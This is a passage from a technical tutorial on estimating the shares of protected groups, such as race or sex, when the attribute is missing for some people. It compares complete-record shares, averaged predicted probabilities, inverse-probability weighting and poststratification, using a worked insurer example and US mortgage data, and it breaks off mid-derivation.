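# Estimating the shares of protected groups from predicted probabilities when the attribute is missing for some people

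## The problem: group shares when the attribute is known for only some people

Organisations that deal with large numbers of people often need to know what fraction belong to each group, such as the fraction of an insurer's policyholders who are women or of a bank's borrowers who are Black. Sex, race, ethnicity and religion are protected attributes, meaning that anti-discrimination law forbids treating people unequally because of them. Insurers call all their policyholders together a portfolio. Here, a portfolio means any set of people whose group shares somebody wants to know, including a bank's borrowers or a health plan's members.

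When an organisation knows the attribute for everyone, it can calculate a group's share by dividing the number of people in the group by the total. In practice, the attribute is often missing for a good part of the portfolio, and the people whose attribute is missing may differ from those who answered. A share calculated only from the known records is then biased, and collecting more records in the same way does not remove the bias. A common correction is to fit a model on the people whose attribute is known, using other information on file, such as age, address or type of policy, to predict the attribute. The analyst then averages the predicted probabilities over the whole portfolio. Whether this gives the right share depends largely on why the attribute is missing.

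### Why the attribute is missing

Sometimes the attribute is missing because the organisation is not allowed to ask for it. According to the FDIC, a federal bank supervisor, US rules on consumer credit forbid lenders to ask about an applicant's race, color, religion, national origin or sex, with exceptions such as legally required monitoring or a lender's test of its own compliance. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2019) points out that credit card and car loan companies must show that they do not discriminate by race, but can at most invite applicants to state their race voluntarily. The paper also reports that health plans can ask new members, but not existing ones, for their race and ethnicity.

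Even where no law restricts collecting the attribute, organizations often avoid it out of custom or caution. Fabris, Esuli and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes*, list privacy-by-design standards, the habit of collecting as little data as possible, and fear of bad press. When organizations do ask, some people refuse to answer because they worry about privacy or fear that the answer will count against them.

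Unlike other US consumer lenders, mortgage lenders must ask every applicant for ethnicity, race and sex. Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Appendix B to Part 1003*, they cannot make anyone answer. If an applicant refuses in person, the lender fills in the field by sight or from the surname. If the applicant refuses by post, telephone or internet, the field stays blank. A company that later buys the loan may leave the attribute out of its own report. *Banks are omitting data about race from home loans* (del Castillo, 2024) cites figures from the National Community Reinvestment Coalition, a US non-profit, that more than 12% of borrowers do not give the information and 90% of loans sold to third parties lack it. (The article says telephone applicants must answer, but the rule treats them like internet applicants.) Dietrich, an economist at the Office of the Comptroller of the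 Currency, a US bank regulator, was already warning in 2001 that race was missing for a growing share of mortgage applicants. In 1999, it was missing for 19.1% of applicants in one category of conventional loans.

### What the shares are for

One use of group shares is to compare them with the population, and this comparison is reliable only if the shares are accurate. The NCRC report that del Castillo covers found that Hispanic borrowers took out 16.5% of home purchase loans in the previous year, close to their share of US adults, and described this as possibly historic.

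Fairness audits need shares too, though less visibly. An audit typically compares how often each group gets a favourable outcome, and the difference between two groups' rates is the demographic disparity. An auditor who does not know each person's group can still work out the rates from shares. Suppose a lender approves 60% of all applicants, and women make up 50% of applicants but 45% of those approved. By Bayes' rule,

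$$P(\text{approved} \mid \text{woman}) = \frac{P(\text{woman} \mid \text{approved})\,P(\text{approved})}{P(\text{woman})} = \frac{0.45 \times 0.60}{0.50} = 54\%,$$

and the same sum for men gives 66%. Now let the auditor put the share of women among applicants at 45%, because women left the field blank more often, and get everything else right. Both rates come out at 60%. An error of five points in one share has wiped out a disparity of twelve.

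Some fair pricing methods use the shares as weights. The discrimination-free insurance price, for instance, averages what a policyholder would pay as a woman and as a man, usually in proportion to the numbers of women and men in the portfolio. An error in the shares therefore leads to an error in the price.

### Notation and the two estimates

Number the people in the portfolio from 1 to $n$. For person $i$, let $X_i$ be the covariates, which are on file for everybody. Let $A_i$ equal 1 if the person belongs to the group and 0 if not, and let $R_i$ equal 1 if the organisation knows $A_i$ and 0 if it doesn't. The people with $R_i = 1$ are the complete records. The target is the average of $A_i$ over all $n$ people.

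The complete-record share is the group's share counted among the complete records only:

$$\frac{\sum_i R_i A_i}{\sum_i R_i}.$$

This is the figure an analyst gets by dropping the blanks, and NCRC adopted it in 2024 for its percentages of loans by race. Earlier analysts had assumed that borrowers who gave no race were mostly white. Jason Richardson, a senior researcher at NCRC, told del Castillo that the loans without race now looked more diverse than that, so the correct approach was to exclude them. But excluding them is harmless only if the borrowers who gave no race have the same racial mix as those who did, and a group can be diverse without having the same mix. NCRC, writing about lending up to 2021, had warned that the rising number of loans without data might create a false impression if online lenders or lenders who sell on their loans favour particular racial groups.

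The alternative starts from the attribute model,

$$p(x) = P(A = 1 \mid X = x),$$

the probability that a person with covariates $x$ belongs to the group. Nobody knows $p(x)$ exactly, so an analyst estimates it from the complete records and writes the estimate $\hat p(x)$. The averaged-prediction estimate of the share is the mean of these predictions over everyone in the portfolio:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \hat p(X_i).$$

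With several groups, each has its own probability, and for any one person the probabilities add up to one.

The observation probability, $e(x) = P(R = 1 \mid X = x)$, is the chance that the organisation knows the attribute of a person with covariates $x$.

### Three kinds of missingness

The standard classification of missing data goes back to *Inference and Missing Data* (Rubin, 1976), which set out when an analyst can ignore the process that caused the data to be missing. When the covariates are fully recorded and only the protected attribute has missing values, the classification is based on what affects the probability that a person's attribute is recorded.

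The attribute is missing completely at random (MCAR) if the chance that it is missing depends on nothing about the person. For example, an insurer's scanner might spoil one form in ten, regardless of whose form it is. The complete records are then a random sample of the portfolio, so a group's share among them differs from its share in the whole portfolio only by chance.

The attribute is missing at random (MAR) if the chance may vary with the covariates but, among people with the same covariates, does not vary with the attribute:

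$$P(R = 1 \mid X = x, A = 1) = P(R = 1 \mid X = x, A = 0) = e(x).$$

The type of lender is a plausible example from mortgages. National Mortgage News' *IMBs fail to include race data in HMDA reporting* describes an analysis in which independent mortgage banks left out race more often than banks and credit unions did. One possible explanation it gives is that institutions with branches see more of their customers in person and can note race by sight. If this fully explained the missing data, applicants to the same type of lender would be equally likely to have their race missing, whatever their race, and the data would be MAR with the type of lender among the covariates.

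Data are missing not at random (MNAR) when the chance that the attribute is recorded depends on the attribute itself, even among people with the same covariates. *Fairness Risks for Group-Conditionally Missing Demographics* (Jiang, Fan and colleagues, 2024) gives everyday examples. People above a certain age may withhold their age when they apply for entry-level jobs, and people who know that others of their race are treated unfairly may be less willing to state their race.

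The kind of gap depends on which covariates are on file, because the definitions refer to them. Suppose online applicants leave race blank more often than branch applicants, the two channels attract different racial mixes, and nothing else affects who leaves race blank. The gaps are MAR if the channel is on file. If that column is deleted, the same gaps become MNAR, because without the channel, a person's race helps predict the chance of a blank. Good covariates can make an otherwise hopeless problem tractable, which is much of the practical case for collecting them.

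*What Is Meant by “Missing at Random”?* (Seaman, Galati and colleagues, 2013) reviewed how statisticians had used these labels and found little consistency. Rubin's paper never mentions MCAR, but it has a condition called "observed at random", which together with missing at random amounts to one version of MCAR. Rubin's definition of missing at random also concerns only the pattern of gaps that occurred, whereas most later authors require the condition to hold for every pattern that could have occurred. This difference led the statisticians Heitjan and Diggle to disagree in print about a data set with no gaps. Heitjan called it missing at random, but Diggle said it was not, because the chance of a gap had depended on the value that might have gone missing.

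A different inconsistency does more harm when estimating group shares. Seaman and colleagues note that some authors call gaps MCAR when they depend on covariates but not on the variable with the gaps. By the definitions above that is MAR, and under MAR the complete-record share can be badly wrong. The phrase "not missing completely at random" can mislead in the opposite direction, because it covers both MAR and MNAR. An author who shows that a method works on such data may have tested only gaps that depend on recorded covariates, which the method can handle. It is safer to check which variables drove the gaps than to rely on the label. Statisticians also often call MAR gaps "ignorable", and Seaman and colleagues worry that practitioners take this to mean they can forget that data are missing. For a group share, MAR does not justify dropping the blanks, but it does make a correction through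 the covariates possible.

### A share is not a set of guesses

Averaging probabilities can give a different share from guessing each person's group and counting the guesses. If 100 people each have a 30% chance of belonging to a group, the average prediction is 30%, which is about right. An analyst who guesses the more likely answer for each person puts nobody in the group and reports a share of zero.

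Errors in the guesses can also cancel out in the shares but still distort estimates of disparities between groups. Chen and colleagues construct a town with two neighbourhoods of 100 applicants each. The rich one has 70 people of race *a* and 30 of race *b*, and the poor one has 30 and 70. A lender approves everyone in the rich neighbourhood and no one in the poor one. Guessing race by neighbourhood puts 60 of the 200 people in the wrong group, yet the estimated shares are correct, at one half each. The lender actually approves 70% of race *a* and 30% of race *b*, a gap of 40 percentage points, but the guessed labels give a gap of 100. Weighting each applicant by the probabilities instead gives the correct gap, but only because race is unrelated to approval within each neighbourhood in this example.

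In machine learning, estimating a group's prevalence directly, without labelling individuals, is called quantification. Fabris and colleagues argue for it partly on privacy grounds. They demonstrate methods that estimate disparities precisely but classify individuals poorly, so a company could audit itself without building a tool that infers a customer's race. Low accuracy on individual predictions is therefore only weak evidence that an estimated share is wrong, and high accuracy doesn't guarantee that the share is right.

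### Covariate shift, calibration and overlap

Three ideas from statistics and machine learning describe the conditions that must hold when a model fitted on the complete records makes predictions for everyone.

Covariate shift means that two populations have different distributions of covariates but the same $p(x)$. For example, the complete records might contain too many older customers, but a 60-year-old in a given town is as likely to be a woman in those records as in the whole portfolio. This happens when the attribute is MAR. Under MNAR, $p(x)$ itself usually differs between the complete records and the others, so a model can fit the complete records perfectly and still predict the wrong probabilities for the others.

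A model is calibrated if, among the people to whom it gives a probability $q$, a fraction $q$ belong to the group. Calibration depends on the population, so a model that is calibrated on the complete records may not be calibrated on the portfolio. For example, if 40% of the people in an insurer's complete records are women, a model that gives every policyholder a 40% chance of being a woman is calibrated on those records. But its average over the portfolio is 40% whatever the true share is.

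Overlap requires that every kind of person in the portfolio have some chance of having a complete record, so that $e(x)$ is always above zero. The health plans that can ask only new members violate this condition if the date of joining is a covariate, because $e(x)$ is then zero for long-standing members and any prediction for them is extrapolation. Leaving the date of joining out of the model formally restores overlap, but it assumes that long-standing and new members with the same remaining covariates have the same ethnic mix. That may well be false if the plan has recently expanded into new areas.

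### What different kinds of evidence can show

Theory can establish that averaging gives the right share under certain conditions, and how large the error is if they fail. But an insurer cannot learn from theory whether its own missing data meet those conditions. In a simulation, the researcher generates both the people and the pattern of missing data, so they know the true share and the true $p(x)$ and can trace an error to its cause. However, simulated people tend to be simple, which makes it easy to find a model of the right form for them.

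Hidden-label experiments start with complete records of real people. The researcher chooses which attributes to delete, runs the method and compares the result with the truth, so the gaps are artificial even though the people are real. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (Tomar, 2025) does this with US census survey records. Some runs delete race and sex labels at random, leaving between 0% and 80% of them. In others, the largest group defined by race and sex keeps its labels at the intended rate and every other group keeps them at a quarter of that rate, which makes the labels missing not at random (MNAR). Tomar found that hiding labels changed an audit's recommended method in 37.3% of comparisons, less often than rerunning the audit with a new random seed and sample (53.8%). This result doesn't show that group shares can be estimated reliably when labels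 are missing, because the evaluation kept every label throughout.

A proxy model predicts an attribute such as race from outside data, such as census tables of surnames and places. Comparing its predictions with recorded race tests the model used in practice on people from the population of interest. However, the comparison covers only people who disclosed their race, so it cannot establish how accurate the model is for those who did not.

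Real incomplete records, by contrast, reflect why people's data are actually missing, including any reluctance to answer, but the true values are unknown. Researchers can still study outcomes for the people whose data are missing. Meehan and Park (2025), in *Racial Disparities in the Mortgage Application Process*, analysed more than 37 million US mortgage applications from 2018 to 2024 and kept "race not provided" as a separate category alongside Black and Hispanic applicants. This avoids guessing these applicants' race but leaves every other group's share uncertain.

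## Theory: why complete records mislead and how averaging predictions corrects them

Suppose an insurer has 10,000 customers. Brokers brought in 3,000 of them, and 80% of these belong to group A. The other 7,000 signed up online, and 30% of these belong to group A. The group has 2,400 + 2,100 = 4,500 members, a true share of 45%. The insurer cannot calculate this share directly because it knows the attribute for only 10% of the broker customers and 30% of the online customers. Within each channel, members of group A are as likely as other customers to have a complete record, so the attribute is missing at random (MAR) as long as the insurer records the channel.

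| | Brokers | Online | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 3,000 | 7,000 | 10,000 |
| Members of group A | 2,400 | 2,100 | 4,500 |
| Complete records | 300 | 2,100 | 2,400 |
| Members of group A among the complete records | 240 | 630 | 870 |

An analyst who drops the records with no group listed estimates group A's share at 870/2,400 = 36.25%, nearly nine percentage points too low. The estimate is low because more than half of group A came through brokers, and broker customers are 30% of the portfolio but only 12.5% of the complete records. The counts in the table ignore chance variation to keep the arithmetic simple.

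### The size of the bias

Treat the customers as independent draws from a large population, and write $E$ for an average over that population. As the portfolio grows, the complete-record share converges to $E[RA]/E[R]$, which is the fraction of people who are both in the group and known to be, divided by the fraction whose attribute is known. The denominator equals $E[e(X)]$, the average observation probability. For the numerator, consider only people with covariates $x$. Under MAR, membership of the group and having a complete record are independent among these people, so a fraction $e(x)p(x)$ of them have both. Averaging over all values of $x$ gives

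$$\text{complete-record share} \;\to\; \frac{E[e(X)\,p(X)]}{E[e(X)]}.$$

The true share is $E[p(X)]$. Subtracting it leaves the bias:

$$\frac{E[e(X)\,p(X)] - E[e(X)]\,E[p(X)]}{E[e(X)]} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(e(X),\,p(X))}{E[e(X)]}.$$

The covariance is negative when the people most likely to belong to the group are the least likely to have complete records. In the example, $E[e(X)] = 0.3 \times 0.1 + 0.7 \times 0.3 = 0.24$ and $E[e(X)p(X)] = 0.3 \times 0.08 + 0.7 \times 0.09 = 0.087$. The covariance is $0.087 - 0.24 \times 0.45 = -0.021$, and dividing it by 0.24 gives −8.75 points, the difference between 36.25% and 45%.

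The error of the complete-record share equals the covariance between $R$ and $A$ across the people in the portfolio, divided by the fraction with complete records. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, shows that this holds exactly for any data set, whatever the reason records are missing. The link between bias and covariance is an old result in survey statistics, where the missing records belong to people who did not respond. *Dealing with nonresponse in survey sampling* (2012) credits it to a 1988 work by Jelke Bethlehem. Under MAR, $R$ and $A$ are unrelated among people with the same covariates, so any covariance between them must come from differences between people with different covariates. An analyst can estimate those differences from the data on file.

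The bias vanishes if everyone has the same observation probability (data missing completely at random, or MCAR). It also vanishes if $p(x)$ is the same for everyone, because then it doesn't matter who answers. Both can vary without causing bias if they are uncorrelated. For example, if older customers answer more often but age is unrelated to group membership and to anything that predicts it, the complete records still have the right mix of groups.

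Bethlehem (2020), in *Working with Response Probabilities*, writes the covariance as a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations. This shows that the bias is large only when the observation probabilities vary a lot, are strongly related to the attribute, and have a low average. An analyst usually knows only the average. Bethlehem also derives an upper limit on the bias from the response rate alone. With a 60% response rate, the limit is 0.816 standard deviations of the variable of interest. For a group that makes up half the population, that is about 41 percentage points, which is too high to be of much practical use.

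Actual biases are often far below such upper bounds. The National Research Council's *Nonresponse in Social Science Surveys* (2013) cites a compilation of 59 studies that found very little correlation between the nonresponse rate and the bias. It also describes a comparison between a five-day opinion survey with a 25% response rate and a longer, more rigorous one that reached 50%.

The two surveys gave statistically indistinguishable results in 77 of 84 comparisons and differed by 4 to 8 points in the other seven. So the share calculated from complete records may be accurate even when a portfolio has many blanks, but we cannot tell from the number of blanks whether it is.

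### Why more records do not help

The covariance and the average observation probability don't depend on the number of customers. With a million customers and the same disclosure rates, there would be 240,000 complete records, and the share among them would still be 36.25%. The usual 95% confidence interval for a proportion would narrow from 34.3% to 38.2% with 2,400 records to 36.1% to 36.4% with 240,000. Both intervals miss the true share, but the narrower one gives more confidence in the wrong answer, which Meng calls the Big Data Paradox.

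Raising the disclosure rates doesn't necessarily help either. If the insurer doubles both rates, to 20% and 60%, the covariance and the average both double, so the share stays at 36.25%. If it instead focuses on the customers who answer most readily and raises only the online rate, from 30% to 50%, it gains 1,400 complete records but the estimate gets worse. Of the 3,800 records it then has, 1,290 are for members of group A, a share of 33.9%. Keeping the online rate at 30% and raising the broker rate to match it would take only 600 more records and would remove the bias entirely. The National Research Council similarly warns that in survey fieldwork, a target for the response rate can push interviewers towards the people most likely to respond.

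The estimate from the insurer's 2,400 complete records is only as accurate as one from a random sample of about 32 customers, which has a typical error of about 8.75 points. Meng made the same comparison for a survey of about 2.3 million people, or 1% of eligible voters, on the 2016 US presidential election. The correlation between responding and reporting a vote for Donald Trump was only about −0.005, yet the estimated vote share was no more accurate than one from a random sample of about 400. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) found that a poll for the 2024 election had bigger errors in states where it had bigger samples.

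In *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation*, Kawano, Vedensky and colleagues (2026) reproduced the effect with census survey records for about 1.5 million Californians. They drew samples of about 74,000 people in which the chance of selection depended on income, and estimated the share with means-tested public health coverage. In a setting calibrated to the average error of real opt-in samples, the raw share was off by 6.1 percentage points, about as accurate as an estimate from 64 randomly chosen records.

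Meng's framework covers only errors caused by who is in the data. *Big data, big problems* (2021) objects to its use on surveys of COVID-19 vaccination because surveys have other sources of error. Meng accepts this limit and applies the identity only where the recorded values can be trusted. For group shares, the recorded values may be wrong when a lender records an applicant's race by sight. The attribute model is also fitted to these wrong entries, so averaging its predictions does not remove the error.

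### Why averaging gives the right share

The argument for averaging has three steps. The law of total probability splits the group's share according to covariates:

$$P(A = 1) = \sum_x P(X = x)\,P(A = 1 \mid X = x) = E[p(X)].$$

This needs no assumptions. In the example, the overall share is 0.3 times the brokers' share plus 0.7 times the online share. The organisation can calculate $P(X = x)$ because it has everyone's covariates. But $p(x)$ describes all people with covariates $x$, and the organisation sees the attribute for only some of them.

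The next step is to show that $p(x)$ is the same among the complete records. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(A = 1 \mid X = x, R = 1) = \frac{P(R = 1 \mid X = x, A = 1)\;p(x)}{e(x)} = \frac{e(x)\,p(x)}{e(x)} = p(x).$$

MAR justifies the middle equality because it lets $e(x)$ replace the probability that a group member's attribute is observed. If group members were less likely to disclose than others with the same covariates, the numerator would be smaller and the complete records would understate $p(x)$. Overlap is necessary because the formula divides by $e(x)$. If the insurer had no complete records for broker customers, the data would be consistent with any share of them belonging to group A, from 0 to 100%.

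Substituting this result into the sum gives

$$P(A = 1) = E\big[P(A = 1 \mid X, R = 1)\big].$$

The outer average is over everyone, and the probability inside it comes from the complete records, so the organisation can estimate both and obtain the averaged-prediction estimate. In the example, the fitted probabilities are 240/300 = 0.8 for brokers and 630/2,100 = 0.3 for online customers. Averaging 3,000 predictions of 0.8 and 7,000 of 0.3 gives 0.45, the true share.

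The average must cover the whole portfolio. The mean prediction over the 2,400 complete records is (300 × 0.8 + 2,100 × 0.3)/2,400 = 36.25%, the same biased figure as before. Averaging over only the people with blanks gives their share, (2,700 × 0.8 + 4,900 × 0.3)/7,600 = 47.8%. An analyst can combine that share with the 870 known members and again get 45%.

Machine-learning researchers arrived at the same estimator while studying how to apply a classifier to a new population. Tasche (2023), in *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation*, derives it from the law of total probability under covariate shift and lists two earlier names for it, "probabilistic classify and count" and "probability estimation and average". In that literature, the complete records are the source population, the portfolio is the target, and the overlap condition requires that every combination of features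 and class found in the target also occur in the source.

Recording a covariate more coarsely can bias the estimated share, just as deleting it can. *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (Tasche, 2022) gives an example with one numerical covariate, where averaging the probabilities predicted from the number itself gives the correct share. Using only whether the number exceeds a threshold gives a wrong share, because the people above the threshold are a different mix in the target population than in the source.

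The bias formula also applies within any group of customers, so an analyst can safely group customers who all have the same $p(x)$ or all have the same $e(x)$, because the covariance within the group is then zero. An analyst choosing covariates should therefore look for variables that predict both the attribute and whether it is known. A variable that predicts the attribute but is unrelated to disclosure given the other covariates can make the estimate more precise, but leaving it out does not cause bias.

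### Weighting the complete records instead

There is another way to use MAR, which requires no attribute model. The analyst keeps only the complete records and gives each one a weight of $1/e(x)$. A broker customer with a complete record had a 10% chance of having one, so that record counts for ten customers. An online record counts for three and a third. The 240 broker members and 630 online members of group A then represent

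$$\frac{240}{0.1} + \frac{630}{0.3} = 2{,}400 + 2{,}100 = 4{,}500$$

customers, or 45% of the portfolio. This is inverse-probability weighting. Kang and Schafer (2008), in *Demystifying Double Robustness*, trace it to work by Horvitz and Thompson in 1952 on surveys, where the designers set the selection probabilities and so knew them. They give a one-line proof, which in the present notation is

$$E\!\left[\frac{RA}{e(X)}\right] = E\!\left[\frac{e(X)\,p(X)}{e(X)}\right] = E[p(X)].$$

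Weighting also relies on MAR and overlap. *Sensitivity analysis for inverse probability weighting estimators via the percentile bootstrap* (2017) notes that weighting would work without MAR if the weights used the probability of observation given both the covariates and the missing variable. Analysts can't normally estimate that probability, but under MAR they can use $e(x)$ instead.

In the example, averaging and weighting give the same estimate for each channel. Suppose channel $c$ has $N_c$ customers, of whom $m_c$ have complete records and $a_c$ are known members of the group. Averaging gives each of the $N_c$ customers a predicted probability of $a_c/m_c$, for an estimated total of $N_c a_c/m_c$ members. Weighting divides $a_c$ by the estimated observation probability, $m_c/N_c$, which gives the same total. The two methods agree whenever both use a separate proportion for each cell,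 meaning each combination of covariate values.

With more covariates, analysts usually have to use models that share information between cells, such as logistic regression, and averaging and weighting can then give different results. Averaging requires a good model of who belongs to the group, while weighting requires a good model of whose attribute is known. Kawano and colleagues explain the difference by how each method removes the covariance that causes the bias. Weighting makes each person's observation probability times their weight constant, so this product has no covariance with $A$. Modelling the attribute removes the part of $A$ that the covariates predict, and the remainder, $A - p(X)$, is unrelated to who was observed. Doubly robust estimates combine the two methods.

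The methods also have different weaknesses when some observation probabilities are very small. If a type of customer has a one in a thousand chance of a complete record, each such record gets a weight of 1,000, and the estimate can jump when one more appears. Kang and Schafer point out that survey designers normally avoid such extremes, but nobody controls the probabilities when people choose whether to respond. The averaged-prediction estimate has no large weights, so it often looks more stable. But its predictions for that type of customer depend mostly on the model's assumptions about how such customers resemble others, and the analyst can't see this from the final average.

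Tasche (2023) suggests using the weighted estimate to cross-check the averaged one. This is useful when the two come from different models, since a large gap means that at least one model is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence, because the estimates always match when both use cell proportions, and both will be wrong if disclosure depends on the attribute itself.

### Poststratification

Survey statisticians have long corrected samples in this way under the name poststratification. They divide the population into cells, such as combinations of age and region, estimate the average answer in each, and combine the averages according to the cells' sizes in the population. Little (1993), in *Post-Stratification*, gives the basic method as a weight for each respondent in cell $h$:

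$$w_h = \frac{r\,P_h}{r_h},$$

where $r$ is the total number of respondents, $r_h$ the number in the cell, and $P_h$ the cell's share of the population according to a census. For the insurer, a broker record gets a weight of 2,400 × 0.3/300 = 2.4 and an online record gets 2,400 × 0.7/2,100 = 0.8. The weighted share is (240 × 2.4 + 630 × 0.8)/2,400 = 45%. The weights have the same three-to-one ratio as the inverse-probability weights and differ only in scale.

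Poststratification is also a special case of the averaged-prediction estimate. *Struggles with Survey Weighting and Regression Modeling* (2007) shows that full poststratification is equivalent to a regression with an indicator for every cell. This regression predicts each cell's observed proportion for everyone in it, so averaging the predictions over the population weights each cell by its share of the population.

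Cells soon become too small to estimate a separate proportion in each. Ten age bands, 100 postal areas, five products and two sales channels make 10,000 cells, but the insurer has only 2,400 complete records. Gelman and Little (1997), in *Postratification into many categories using hierarchical logistic regression*, replaced the separate proportions with a hierarchical logistic regression for a yes-or-no variable. This model pulls the estimates for cells with few records towards what the other cells predict. The combined method is now called multilevel regression and poststratification. According to *Bounding MrP* (2026), it is the standard way for political scientists to estimate opinion in states or districts from a national survey.

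*Unit Level Modeling of Survey Data for Small Area Estimation* (2019) adds that a hierarchical model can make estimates even for cells with no respondents. These estimates are still extrapolation, because the model does not restore overlap.

*Bounding MrP* emphasises that the method needs the population's joint distribution of covariates, such as how many people in a district are young, female and university-educated. A pollster may not have this, because census tables may give only separate totals for each characteristic. An organisation with a customer file, such as an insurer, already has every customer's full set of covariates, so it can average predictions over its actual customers without estimating how many people have each combination of characteristics.

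The National Research Council describes a success and a failure of such adjustments. In a 2005 US survey on adult education, women were more likely to respond than men, and weighting by sex resolved the problem. In surveys about volunteering, volunteers are more likely to respond than other people in the same demographic group. Adjusting for demographics cannot correct that bias, because the data are missing not at random (MNAR).

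### How uncertain the estimate is

Even when the assumptions hold, the averaged-prediction estimate has sampling error. For a model flexible enough to reproduce the cell proportions, its error in large samples is approximately the average over all $n$ people of

$$p(X_i) - E[p(X)] + \frac{R_i}{e(X_i)}\big(A_i - p(X_i)\big).$$

The difference between the first two terms reflects which kinds of people happen to be in the portfolio. The last term reflects the error in $\hat p(x)$, which comes from the limited number of complete records. Given a person's covariates, it averages zero, so it is uncorrelated with the rest and the variances add. Its variance for people with covariates $x$ is $p(x)(1 - p(x))/e(x)$, because a yes-or-no variable has variance $p(1-p)$ and a smaller observation probability leaves fewer records to estimate it from. The variance of the estimated share is therefore

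$$\frac{1}{n}\left(E\!\left[\frac{p(X)(1 - p(X))}{e(X)}\right] + \mathrm{Var}(p(X))\right).$$

This is the efficiency bound for a single average. Hahn derived the corresponding bound for treatment effects in 1998, and *On regression-adjusted imputation estimators of the average treatment effect* (2022) uses Hahn's bound as its benchmark. In the example, the first term is 0.3 × 0.16/0.1 + 0.7 × 0.21/0.3 = 0.97 and the second is 0.0525. Dividing their sum by 10,000 and taking the square root gives a standard error of about 1.0 percentage point, so a 95% interval runs from about 43% to 47%. A random sample of about 2,420 customers would be equally precise. Before the correction, the estimate from the 2,400 complete records was only as accurate as one from a random sample of 32 customers.

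The formula treats the 10,000 customers as a draw from a larger population. If the insurer wants to estimate the share only among its current customers, their mix of channels is fixed and the 2,400 known attributes contribute no error. Replacing $1/e(X)$ with $1/e(X) - 1$ and dropping $\mathrm{Var}(p(X))$ gives the variance for this case, and the standard error falls to about 0.9 points.

An analyst who treats the predictions as data can badly understate the uncertainty. The 10,000 predictions have a standard deviation of 0.23, and dividing by the square root of 10,000 gives a standard error of 0.23 percentage points, less than a quarter of the correct figure. This calculation includes only $\mathrm{Var}(p(X))$ and ignores that all 3,000 broker predictions come from the same 300 records. If those records happen to put the broker share at 83% instead of 80%, every broker prediction is three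 points too high, and averaging over more customers does not cancel the error.

Filling in missing group labels with random draws still understates the standard error. If the analyst draws each label once from the predicted probabilities and then treats all 10,000 labels as real, the usual formula for a proportion gives a standard error of 0.5 percentage points, about half the correct one. The drawn labels vary from person to person as real ones would, but the formula leaves out the uncertainty in the fitted model used to draw them.

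One remedy is the bootstrap, in which the analyst repeatedly resamples the customers with replacement, refits the attribute model, and averages its predictions over the resampled portfolio. The spread of the resulting shares estimates the standard error. Kawano and colleagues describe a Bayesian alternative, which draws many plausible sets of model coefficients and, for each set, simulates an outcome for everyone in the population. The spread of the simulated shares reflects uncertainty about both the coefficients and individuals' outcomes. Neither approach accounts for the possibility that the model is wrong or that MAR does not hold.

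The weighted estimate can be less precise than the averaged one, depending on how the analyst calculates the weights. If the insurer knew the true observation probabilities and divided the weighted count by 10,000, the standard error in the example would be 1.7 points. If chance produced 330 complete broker records instead of 300, weights of ten would make them represent 3,300 broker customers, even though the insurer knows it has 3,000. Dividing by the sum of the weights, which Kang and Schafer say often improves precision, reduces the standard error to 1.2 points. Calculating the weights from the disclosure rates observed in each channel reduces it to 1.0, because the weighted and averaged estimates are then identical.

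The insurer can also use the variance formula to decide which records to collect next. Records for another 300 randomly chosen broker customers would cut the standard error from 1.01 to 0.88 points, whereas records for 300 online customers would cut it only to 0.98. The broker records are more useful because the insurer has so few of them, and each currently determines the predictions for ten customers.

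## Theory: what goes wrong when the attribute model is wrong, and what can repair it

The argument for averaging used the true probabilities $p(x)$, but an analyst only has the estimates $\hat p(x)$. These can be wrong even with unlimited data if the model leaves out a covariate that matters or assumes the wrong shape for a relationship. Write the error for people with covariates $x$ as

$$\delta(x) = \hat p(x) - p(x).$$

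In a large portfolio, the averaged-prediction estimate converges to $E[\hat p(X)]$. The true share is $E[p(X)]$, so the bias is $E[\delta(X)]$, the average error over everyone. Errors in opposite directions can cancel, so a model that is ten percentage points too high for half the customers and ten too low for the other half still gives the right share.

### When the errors cancel

Many common fitting methods have the balance property, which means that on the records used for fitting, the mean prediction equals the observed share:

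$$\sum_i R_i\,\hat p(X_i) = \sum_i R_i A_i.$$

If the attribute is missing at random (MAR), this becomes $E[e(X)\hat p(X)] = E[e(X)p(X)]$ in large samples, so $E[e(X)\delta(X)] = 0$. The covariance between $e$ and $\delta$ is $E[e\delta] - E[e]E[\delta]$. With the first term gone, rearranging gives

$$E[\delta(X)] = -\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(e(X),\,\delta(X))}{E[e(X)]}.$$

The bias of the complete-record share was $\mathrm{Cov}(e, p)/E[e]$. The new formula has the same form, with $p - \hat p$, the part of $p$ that the model misses, in place of $p$. Model error therefore biases the share when it is related to who discloses, but a model can be quite poor in other respects without biasing it.

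The table compares three attribute models for the earlier example of an insurer with 3,000 broker customers and 7,000 online customers. All three models have the balance property.

| Attribute model | Prediction for brokers | Prediction for online | Mean over complete records | Mean over portfolio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 80% | 30% | 36.25% | 45% |
| Channel effect shrunk | 60% | 32.86% | 36.25% | 41% |
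| Channel left out | 36.25% | 36.25% | 36.25% | 36.25% |

Without the sales channel, the model predicts the complete-record share for everyone, so averaging its predictions corrects nothing. Penalised regression, which pulls coefficients towards zero to avoid overfitting, can produce a model like the shrunk one. The shrunk model's prediction for the brokers is 20 points too low, and balance then raises the online figure to 690/2,100 = 32.86%. The covariance between $e$ and $\delta$ is 0.0096, and dividing it by 0.24 gives the four-point error.

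For any model of this form that keeps balance, the estimated share is 29% plus a fifth of the broker prediction. Stronger shrinkage moves the estimate steadily from 45% back to 36.25%. Kang and Schafer describe the same two extremes for linear regression, where the estimate approaches the average of the known values as the model's predictive power falls to zero, and the average of the full sample as prediction becomes perfect.

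All three models reproduce the observed 870 members among the 2,400 complete records, so comparing predicted and observed totals cannot distinguish a model that gives 45% from one that gives 36.25%. Because the errors cancel among the complete records by construction, the whole bias comes from the people with blanks. The shrunk model predicts 540 too few members among the 2,700 brokers with blanks and 140 too many among the 4,900 online customers with blanks. The net shortfall is 400 people, or four percentage points of the portfolio.

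### Which models have the balance property

Logistic regression gets the property from its intercept. The analyst chooses coefficients to maximise the log-likelihood

$$\sum_i R_i\big[A_i \log \hat p(X_i) + (1 - A_i)\log(1 - \hat p(X_i))\big],$$

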